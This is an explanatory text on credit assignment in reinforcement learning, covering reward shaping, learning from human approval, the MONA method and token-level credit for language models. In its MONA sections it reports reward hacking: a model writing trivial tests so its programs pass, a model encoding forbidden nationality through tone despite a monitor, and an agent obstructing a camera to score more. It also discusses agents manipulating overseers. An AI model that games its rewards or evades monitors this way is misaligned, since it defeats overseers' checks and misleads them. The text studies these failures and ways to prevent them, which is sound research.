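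Suppose the program earns a reward of 1 for each metre the bicycle moves towards a distant goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer during one half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other. Each lap earns 40, no matter how many laps the program has already ridden.

Penalizing the learner for wasted time may not solve this. In an example of Klassen's, an agent moves along a row of four positions towards a goal that gives a reward of 100, and every move gives a reward of −1. If the trainer adds 3 for each move forward, a move forward and a move back together give 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. An agent that goes back and forth for long enough therefore gets more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

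### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the new situation and γ is the learner's own discount factor. Whatever potential the designer chooses, the best policy (rule for choosing actions) under the new rewards is also the best under the original ones, and vice versa.

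The proof consists of adding up the discounted shaping rewards over T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on the starting state, so the totals for all courses of action from that state change by the same amount and their order stays the same.

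For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, with no discounting. The program now loses 40 on the half of the lap that leads away from the goal, so the lap earns nothing. Every other loop also earns nothing, because it ends where it began and Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0. In Klassen's row of positions, a step back now loses an extra 3, so each trip back and forth loses 2.

When learning is divided into episodes, the last potential does not shrink to zero. Suppose the café robot's shift ends after 100 steps, and standing beside a table with a full glass has a potential of 10. A robot that stands there when the shift ends keeps 10 points without delivering anything. Devlin and colleagues therefore give the end of every episode a potential of zero, so the final step takes the 10 points back.

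Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the original rewards or how the world responds to actions, only shaping rewards of this form are certain to be safe. A designer who knows more may be able to use other forms safely, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

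### Where a good potential comes from

The theorem protects the learner's goal from a bad potential but does not provide a good one. Shaping lowers the value of every situation by its potential. If the potential equals V, the value of the situation under the best policy, the shaped reward is

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the same expression as the temporal-difference error. It averages zero for the best action and is negative on average for any worse one. A learner that cared only about the next reward would then act perfectly. But anyone who could write down this potential would already have solved the task.

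Designers therefore use rough estimates. Klassen describes a grid on which a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each square's potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away had a potential of −10. On another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag collected. Both potentials sped up learning, but the designer already knew where the agent should go.

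*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes this point precise. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. If both learners choose actions by comparing estimates within the current situation, their behaviour is indistinguishable. The shaping rewards contain only what the designer believed before learning began, even though they look like feedback on what the learner has just done. A single learner with a poor potential starts with wrong value estimates and needs extra time to correct them.

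### Potentials in a team

With several learners, there may be no single best policy to preserve. Researchers usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no learner can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, however many of the learners receive shaping rewards. The telescoping sum applies to each learner separately, so as long as the others keep to their policies, shaping changes the return from each of that learner's possible policies by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

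Potentials can still affect which equilibrium the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game for two learners. The first can choose a safe option with a reward of 9. Otherwise, both choose between a and b, and the reward is 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Only the safe option and the two ways of matching are equilibria.

| Extra reward | What the learners ended up doing |
|---|---|
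| None | Matched 72% of the time |
| Potential that favoured matching | Matched 100% of the time |
| Potential that favoured mismatching | Took the safe option |
| Payments of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the states that lead to a mismatch | Mismatched |

The learners with the bad potential probably tried mismatching early, lost 10 points and came to avoid the risky choice. They settled on the safe option after about 10,000 games, whereas learners without shaping took 29,000 games to settle. The payments in the last row did not come from a potential, so they could change the equilibria, and the 30 points for a mismatch outweighed the loss of 10.

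Devlin and colleagues combined potentials with difference rewards in two ways. The first method keeps the team's score as the reward and uses the score the team would get without the learner as the potential, so nobody has to design a potential. This method preserves the equilibria of the team's score. The second adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward and preserves only the equilibria of the difference reward, which may differ from those of the team's score if a learner's actions influence what the others do later.

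In one test, 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, each at its best with seven agents. An even spread of 20 per section scores 5.7. The best arrangement scores 10.3 by putting seven agents on each of four sections and crowding the other 72 onto the fifth. Agents with difference rewards learned 23.8 times faster when a potential steered each of them to a place in this arrangement. The automatic potential did better than the team score alone and, when each agent made five moves instead of one, also beat the hand-written potential used without difference rewards.

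A potential can help even if it contains little knowledge of the task. On a large grid, four agents had to observe points of interest near the corners. Adding a potential that only encouraged them to leave the centre to difference rewards improved the result by 196%. But in the beach problem, a potential that attracted agents to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final score.

### Three meanings of "good"

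A person who watches a learner and says "good" or "bad" also provides frequent feedback that a program can store as one number. Suppose the café robot carries a full glass slowly across the room and its trainer says "good". The robot can record this as +1, but how it should use that number depends on what the number measures.

A learner could treat a person's +1 for approval as a reward and look for the behaviour that brings the largest total over time. An action might then be worth taking just because it leads to more praise later.

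TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, treats a trainer's +1 as a judgement of the action's long-run worth. Knox and Stone reasoned that trainers already consider an action's consequences when they judge it, so the program should not add up future praise as well. The program learns to predict how the trainer would rate each action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. People trained such a program to clear dozens of lines in Tetris within a few games. Programs that learned from the game's score needed many more games but eventually did much better.

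COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the +1 as an advantage, meaning a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. It uses the same rule as the café robot's gripping module, with the trainer's feedback in place of the prediction error. If the trainer says "good" after a firmer grip than usual, the usual force increases.

How the robot counts a trainer's silence matters once the robot improves, because trainers often stop praising behavior they have come to expect. The table shows what could happen if the robot counts silence as 0.

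| Meaning of "good" | What the learner does with it | When praise for careful carrying stops |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | Seeks the largest total over time | Looks for another source of praise |
| The action's long-run worth (TAMER) | Takes the action with the highest predicted feedback | May switch to an action that last earned a little praise |
| Better than current behaviour (COACH) | Makes the action more likely | Keeps carrying carefully |

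MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to give feedback to a virtual dog whose performance improved, stayed the same or got worse. People rated the same behaviour more highly if the dog had done worse before. This fits the idea that people compare the dog's behaviour with how it behaved before. If they were rating the long-run worth of an action, the dog's earlier behaviour should not affect their ratings.

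### Loops made of praise

Mark Ho and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, examined whether people's feedback suits a learner that maximises reward. People taught a virtual dog to reach a door by following a path instead of crossing a garden. A teacher who expected the dog to maximise reward would have to make sure that no loop earned more praise than punishment. Instead, people praised steps in the right direction and often punished mistakes too little to cancel the praise.

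Suppose a dog earns +1 for each step along the path to a door and −0.5 for each step back. A dog that maximises its total can gain 0.5 each time it steps forward and back, and has no reason to reach the door, where the praise ends. In three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use praise and punishment to communicate which action was right, rather than to create rewards for the dog to maximise.

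Knox and Stone had described the same problem in 2012 under the name "positive circuits". Trainers tend to give more praise than punishment, so a learner that gives weight to distant future praise may repeat a loop endlessly to collect it instead of finishing the task. They found that, in tasks with a goal, learners had to discount future praise heavily to learn what the trainer intended.

Potential-based shaping would also remove these loops in principle, but the trainer would have to take back on every backward step exactly what they gave for the forward step. It is easier for the trainer if the program ignores future praise. Looping then has no special advantage, because the program never adds up the praise for its steps.

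### What approval settles

Approving individual actions solves much of the temporal credit problem. Suppose a trip involves 20 random decisions that each add 0 or 1 to its score. A robot that receives only the total needs 4 × 19 = 76 trips to measure the effect of one decision, by the same calculation as for the coin-flipping units. If the trainer grades every decision separately, two trips are enough. Approving an outcome, such as saying "well carried" after the delivery, is no better than giving the total, because the approval applies to all 20 decisions together.

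Some of the credit assignment problem remains even when people judge single actions. People take a fraction of a second to react, so TAMER spreads each response over several recent actions. More importantly, someone still has to work out what a decision will lead to, and approval moves this job from the learner to the trainer.

Neither kind of approval solves the structural problem of working out which part of the learner is responsible for an outcome. The trainer can see the robot close its fingers too early, but the cause may be a vision module that estimated the glass to be two centimetres closer than it was.

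Approval can also strengthen a bad process that happens to produce a good action. A robot may slow down in the children's corner because it recognises children or because the carpet there is red. If both processes contribute, approval reinforces both, and the robot may later drive too fast past a child on a blue carpet.

### Agents that act on approval

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building advanced AI systems as approval-directed agents instead of goal-directed ones. An approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length.

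One argument for this design is that errors in the feedback may do less damage. In 2016, OpenAI described a program playing a boat-racing game that had learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly for points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each turn of the boat would have had no reason to approve of turning back.

Another argument for approval-directed agents is that they should be less likely to deceive their overseers. An agent that maximises its future ratings can gain by manipulating the person who gives them. An approval-directed agent instead evaluates each plan by its overseer's present standards, and people who understand a plan to manipulate them will normally reject it.

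The overseer's competence then limits what the agent can learn. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A program that needed a person's approval for each move would have had little chance of learning it. The same difficulty arises with ordinary decisions. An overseer may not be able to tell whether sending an email was wise until the reply arrives, but a learner trained on outcomes can wait for that reply.

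Defenders answer that judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, so the agent may find good plans that its overseer would have missed. They add that the overseer can be a slow and expensive team of experts with AI assistants, because the agent only has to learn to predict the team's verdicts. They also argue that if an action's consequences take decades to appear, somebody has to predict them under any training method.

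Human approval works best as a signal when the overseer understands the agent's options. If the agent proposes a strategy in a field the overseer doesn't know, the overseer can only guess whether to approve it. Overseers also can't rate billions of decisions themselves, so a learned model has to predict their ratings, and the agent may find actions for which the predicted rating is too high.

Approval resembles reward shaping with the overseer's unstated judgement as the potential. But a learner with potential-based shaping still maximises the original reward, so experience can eventually correct a bad potential, whereas a learner that considers only the approval of its next action adopts the overseer's mistakes. Which method to use depends on whether the overseer's predictions are more trustworthy than the outcome reward.

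### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, developed a method for cases in which the reward for the outcome deserves less trust. They call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner chooses its action aᵢ in situation sᵢ to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

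MONA maximises only

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by preparing a later trick, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

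The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods used the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let rewards for later steps affect the training of earlier steps.

In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then a program. It received one grade for the correctness of the tests and another for the number of tests that the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The grade for its test-writing step did not depend on whether the program succeeded, much as a subordinate in Dayan and Hinton's hierarchy received a reward for obeying a mistaken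 command.

In a lending task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Both models learned to avoid almost all penalties. But the model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

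In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still hid the nationality in the tone, so pressure from the monitor can't fully explain the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues think the model probably avoided mentioning nationality even before this training.

An experiment on longer sequences used a small grid on which an agent should push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can push in both. Each block adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that obstructs the camera takes 30, their total rewards are 0.90 and 1.70.

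Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. The approval it received came from the values of a well-behaved policy. When the researchers added noise to this approval, agents had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some agents that looked an intermediate distance ahead did well without blocking the camera.

The researchers designed these tasks so that ordinary learners would tend to learn tricks, and MONA's success at avoiding them follows almost directly from how it works. In the programming task, for example, the reward for passing tests never affects how the model learns to write them. The more informative finding is that crude approval was enough for good results, even though the grade for the tests ignored how much of the problem they covered. The model's earlier training probably helped, because nothing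 in the grade taught it to write varied tests.

### Approval that depends on results

MONA loses its protection if approval depends on what an action turns out to cause. In a version of the lending task, the researchers based the approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed model made after reading it. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone, because the fixed model responded to it.

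Outcomes can also influence approval indirectly. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how useful a rewritten application will be. Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will then reward the trick without knowing about it.

Farquhar and colleagues consider approval safest when the overseer asks whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. But this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and credits each step accordingly has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

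MONA also cannot prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers. Each step must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge, which may severely restrict a very capable agent. Short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted agent either. Richard Ngo warned in 2020 that a model could still learn to optimise internally, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from training.

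In January 2025, MONA's creators advised against using it for systems of the time, except where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. MONA prevents an agent from learning strategies that people can't understand, including good ones, and they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They compared training against an imperfect monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because it removes the failures the monitor can detect and may leave the ones it can't.

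## Language models trained on one score per answer

A program can replace the overseer when a task's result is easy to check. It can compare a numerical answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or run code on test cases. Developers often train language models on such tasks with an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a long solution can contain thousands of tokens. Backpropagation assigns most of the structural credit, but the reward doesn't identify which tokens made the answer right or wrong, so the main difficulty is temporal credit.

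### The same credit for every token

GRPO, the method that evolution strategies competed against on arithmetic puzzles, is short for group relative policy optimization. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and the advantage of each answer is

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the model gives eight answers and two are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token gets its answer's advantage, so training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. This is REINFORCE with the group's mean score as the baseline, plus division by the standard deviation and a limit on the size of each update.

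When one answer in four is correct, the score carries an average of 0.25 × log₂ 4 + 0.75 × log₂ (4/3) = 0.81 bits of information. For a 1,000-token answer, that is less than a thousandth of a bit per token. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Every Step Counts* that a solution full of repetitive or mistaken steps earns the full reward if its last step is right. A model that makes an algebra slip and later fixes it gets +1.73 for the slip as well as the fix. Only averaging over many answers corrects this, as with a bad turn in the Snarc's maze.

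The model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards, because each reward equals the mean and each answer's advantage is therefore 0. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all eight rewards are equal is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 10% when p is 0.25 and 92% when p is 0.01. A model trained with GRPO therefore seldom learns from problems that are very hard or very easy for it.

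### Rewards for intermediate steps

Process rewards add a number for each step. Dai and colleagues used them to train models that translate questions into database queries. The model can run trial queries and see their results before giving its final query. A trial query gets 0 if it fails to run or repeats an earlier one. Otherwise it gets 1 plus the fraction of the correct result that it returns. If the correct result has four cells and a trial query returns three of them, the reward is 1.75.

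An exploratory query may find little but make the next one possible. Each step's value is therefore half its own reward plus half the next step's value, so a query that earns 1 just before a last trial query that earns 2 has a value of 1.5. Every step also receives the outcome reward, discounted by 2% for each step that separates it from the end. The system compares both kinds of value across all steps in the group and weights them equally, so a good step in a failed attempt can get positive credit.

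On a set of database benchmarks, this raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights to 81.4%, compared with 78.2% for GRPO. The gain over GRPO fell from 3.2 points with that model to 2.0 with 8 billion weights and 1.6 with 30 billion. Another method that gives credit to steps reached 80.1% with the smallest model, so it achieved more than half of the 3.2-point gain without these particular rewards.

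The reward rule requires the correct result, and a query that returns a whole table could earn the full reward of 2. The final query earns only the outcome reward, which limits what the model can gain by returning whole tables.

Most tasks have no such rule. Developers can train a separate model to score steps, but this requires either human labels for the steps or many sampled continuations to estimate how good each step is. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that models trained to score whole answers tend to favour long or flattering ones, and that there is much less research on models that score steps.

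Learners can also exploit process rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to judge answers and write critiques, with a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured only how many of the human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Under a stricter measure, it eventually learned to repeat the same critique, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the program that compared critiques to check for repetition first.

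### A value for every token

A critic can assign finer credit using only the final score as feedback. It estimates the probability that the answer will be correct, given the text so far, and each token's credit is the change in this estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.6 when the model picks a wrong formula, which lowers it to 0.2. The model then corrects the mistake and finishes correctly, which raises the estimate to 1. The formula gets −0.4 and the correction +0.8, whereas GRPO would give both the same positive advantage. As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate estimates cancel, so the credits add up to the final reward minus the first estimate.

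Critics for language models are often inaccurate. Given half a solution, a critic has to predict both the right answer and how the model will continue. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, made this easier by also giving the critic the model's other answers to the same question and their rewards. The average of those rewards is a good first estimate, which the critic can refine by comparing the unfinished solution with successful and failed attempts. The model being trained isn't given the other answers or their rewards, so it doesn't come to depend on them.

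The critic's input must not include the rest of the answer it is judging or the answer's reward. If the input included a reward of 1, the critic would estimate 1 at every token, and every difference would be 0. When Manvi and colleagues trained a critic with this information, its training error fell to zero, but its estimates did not correlate with those of a critic trained without it.

To find the true values, the researchers restarted each unfinished answer eight times from the same point and averaged the results. Giving the critic the other attempts cut its error from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third of an answer. The researchers then used the critic to train a model with 1.7 billion weights on 1,024 answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics tests.

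| Training method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 45.6 | 72.4 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 58.1 | 79.6 |
| Ordinary critic, token-level credit | 11.5 | 47.8 | 71.5 |
| New critic, credit mostly from the final reward | 16.6 | 57.4 | 79.8 |
| New critic, token-level credit | 29.3 | 70.3 | 84.7 |

With an ordinary critic, token-level credit was much worse than giving every token the same advantage, so finer credit helps only if it is accurate. The comparison with GRPO is somewhat uneven because the critic was also trained on a large earlier collection with 32 answers to each problem. But the ordinary critic was trained on the same collection, so the data alone can't explain the difference. The experiments covered one small model, one subject and one round of training with a fixed critic.

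### Rewards for particular tokens

Many tasks have several rewards. A database query might earn one for following the required format, one for running without an error and one for returning the right result. GRPO adds the rewards together before standardising the total, so two answers with different faults can get the same advantage. An earlier method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately but still gives the total to every token. A correct column name can then lose credit because a format marker is missing elsewhere.

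Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, direct each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns. For each one, they write down what its checker knows, such as the required format, the error message or the correct query. The model then rereads its own answer twice, once with the information from all the checkers and once with one checker's information missing. The more this changes the model's prediction at a token, the more relevant the token is to that checker's reward. The weight of a token is

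0.5 + 0.5 × (change at this token / average change in the answer).

Suppose a query fails because it reads from a table that doesn't exist, and the advantage for running without an error is −0.58. If the prediction at the table's name changes three times as much as the average, the name has a weight of 2 and gets −1.16. A token whose prediction doesn't change gets −0.29. The weights average 1, so the method redistributes the credit without changing the total.

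With a model of 7 billion parameters, this method averaged 73.2% on database queries, compared with 71.6% for GDPO and 70.9% for GRPO. When the researchers shuffled the credit weights among the tokens of each answer, the average fell to 71.0%, so the gain depended on which tokens received the credit. In tasks with five to thirteen separate instructions, two models gained 2.4 and 3.2 points over GDPO on a test with new kinds of instruction, but one of the models lost 1.8 points on another test.

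The gain in learning speed was clearest when a model was learning to call software tools. After ten updates, it used the right format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO, but the final accuracies were close. The rereading made each update 10% to 20% slower. The method works only for rewards whose basis can be written as text that changes the model's predictions, which excludes a reward for keeping answers short.

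### Rereading an answer after an error message

When a program crashes, the error message often gives the line and the input that caused the failure. GRPO reduces all of this to a reward of 0. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method that uses the message itself, called self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's predictions. In SDPO, the model imitates itself as it would be if it had already seen the feedback:

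1. The model answers a question.
2. It receives feedback, such as an error message or a successful answer from another attempt at the same question.
3. The same model gets the question and the feedback together. It doesn't write a new answer, but recalculates the probability of each token in the old one.
4. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with it.

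The credit for a token is

ln [P(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / P(token | question, answer so far)].

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes code that counts up to and including n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of the part that adds 1 to the upper limit from 0.9 to 0.1. The credit for that part is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. If the probability of the word "return" stays at 0.99, its credit is 0. SDPO also gives credit to tokens the model could have written instead, so the model can learn what to write as well as what to avoid. If the probability of closing the bracket right after n rises from 0.05 to 0.8, the credit for doing so is ln 16 = +2.8.

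The main test used 131 competition programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, started at 27.9%. An improved version of GRPO raised this to 41.2%, and SDPO raised it to 48.8%. SDPO needed a quarter as many answers to match GRPO's final result. On science questions and tool use, the only feedback was a successful answer from the same group. Across five such tasks and two models, SDPO reached 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better in some cases, including biology. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average.

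Hübotter and colleagues also separated the effect of the text from the effect of token-level credit. They averaged the credits over each answer, so every token in an answer received the same number, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO. Its number reflected how the error message had changed the model's assessment of its answer. Credit for individual tokens did better, and credit for the 100 most likely tokens at each position did best.

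Error messages are particularly useful when every attempt fails. A binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from until its first success, but each failed program can produce a different error. On problems that the original model solved in fewer than 3% of batches of 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. The lead was slight with the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-weight model from the older Qwen2.5 series. Mixing in some of GRPO's advantage helped a model with 0.6 billion weights but slightly hurt the one with 8 billion. Small models apparently interpret the feedback too poorly to assign themselves credit reliably.

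### Revising, predicting and restarting

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a judge criticise a model's first answer to help the model write a better second one. One of their two methods then trains the model to give the second answer on its first attempt, without the criticism. The method still uses the reward to determine whether an answer is worth imitating.

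If the criticism makes all eight second attempts correct, comparing them with one another, as GRPO does, gives each an advantage of 0. Song and colleagues therefore use the mean score of the first attempts as the baseline. If two of the eight first attempts were correct, each second attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Their other method trains the model to predict the criticism, alongside ordinary training on the reward. The model then has a whole paragraph of text to learn from when an answer fails. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct for a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

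| Task | Before | GRPO | Imitating second attempts | Predicting criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The imitation method did worse when the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the text mattered. However, the judge was a much stronger model, with 235 billion weights, so some of the gains may come from information it supplied that GRPO had no access to.

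A feedback-conditional policy dispenses with the reward altogether. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, argue that a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos might both score 0.8, although they need different changes. They train a model to reproduce its earlier answers when its prompt contains the question and the comments each answer received. Afterwards, users put the comment they would like to be able to make into the prompt. The model should then produce an answer o to a question x with probability

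P(o | x, comment) ∝ P(o | x) × P(comment | x, o).

Suppose the model writes slow programs 80% of the time and fast ones 20%. Reviewers call 10% of the slow programs and 60% of the fast ones "correct and efficient". Slow programs with that comment then make up 8% of all programs and fast ones 12%, so a model that has the comment in its prompt should write a fast program 60% of the time. In a second stage, the model generates answers with a favourable comment in its prompt, receives new comments and trains on those. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat GRPO.

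This method trains a model on which whole answers receive which comments, so it uses written feedback without assigning credit to individual tokens. It also has no reward to correct for a mistaken comment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained with feedback in their prompts may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *STRIDE*. A second model, the verifier, comments on each step of a failed solution and identifies the first mistake. The original model then restarts from that step and from each earlier one, with the comments in its prompt. The reward depends only on whether each new final answer is correct. If bad advice makes all the new attempts fail, they all have an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

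GPT-5, serving as the judge, found that the verifier correctly located only 8% of mistakes early in training and 68% later, although the verifier was rewarded only for predicting whether the final answer was right. If only some attempts succeed, a lucky solution that followed bad advice still gets positive credit, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that the design guarantees harmless updates is too strong.

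STRIDE averaged 51.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for GRPO and 46.1% for a method that converts the verifier's comments into scores for each step. Three of the tests have only 30 or 40 problems. Seven more correct answers on those three account for about four-fifths of STRIDE's lead over the scoring method. On the larger MATH-500 test, adding step scores to STRIDE lowered its result from 84.6% to 82.6%. Restarting from several steps without any comments reached 79.1%, so part of the benefit came from choosing better places to restart.

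### Why text works here

The argument for content-poor signals depends on two assumptions, that modules lack a common vocabulary and that the sender can't work out a suitable message for each one. Both hold inside a language model. A single weight can't interpret an error message about division by zero, and the software that produces the message has no information about the weights.

But the message goes to the model as a whole, which learned to read error messages during its earlier training. The model rereads its answer and converts the message into credit for tokens. Backpropagation then converts that credit into a separate number for each weight. Each weight still gets feedback specific to it, but the sender of the message doesn't have to write that feedback. The managers in Demski's example of the firm translated a fall in profits in much the same way.

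The translation can only be as good as the model's understanding, which fits the finding that SDPO helps larger models more. Translation also works without feedback in words. Manvi and colleagues' critic received only answers and their scores, but it could identify where the answers went right or wrong by reading them. In a pipeline of several models, someone must also decide which model should receive the feedback.

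### Credit for stock phrases

A model that gives itself credit can reward the wrong things. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, worked out what SDPO's credits measure. They assume that the model's predictions with and without the feedback belong to one consistent probability distribution. The credits for an answer then add up to

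ln [P(feedback | question, answer) / P(feedback | question)].

A token gets positive credit if it makes the answer's actual feedback easier to predict. Choosing the right algorithm can do this, but so can a phrase that tends to appear in successful answers to any question. In one programming answer, "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

The remedy is to reread the answer with the same feedback but an unrelated question. If a token is still likely, it probably has little to do with the original question, so the method subtracts a tenth of its log-probability in that setting from its credit. This adds about 1% to training time. Averaged over science and tool use, it raised SDPO's score from 66.0% to 67.0% with Qwen3-8B and from 63.8% to 68.2% with an OLMo model. On tool use alone, the OLMo model scored 61.5% with SDPO, 64.4% with GRPO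 and 67.4% with the corrected SDPO. The tool-use test has only 68 questions, so these differences are well within its margin of error. Subtracting more than a tenth made the results worse, because it also removed useful credit.

### Where the plain score did as well

SDPO's programming result has a more serious weakness. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that the model was tested on the same problems it trained on, and that the test only added new test cases for each program. They instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost on the new problems after 200 updates.

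| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the training problems, the new results agreed with the original ones. SDPO was ahead after 80 updates, when the original comparison ended. GRPO overtook it after about 160 with both Qwen models. Qwen3-14B also produced fewer distinct solutions after SDPO, which suggests that it had memorised particular programs. Each half contained only about 65 problems, and SDPO might do better with thousands, but GRPO learned something general from the same few problems.

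Researchers disagree about which method is better on science and tool use. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average percentage over the same five tasks.

| Source | Before | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | 49.5 | 70.4 | 72.0 |
| Shen and colleagues | 47.5 | 58.4 | 66.0 |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | 49.6 | 67.0 | 66.1 |

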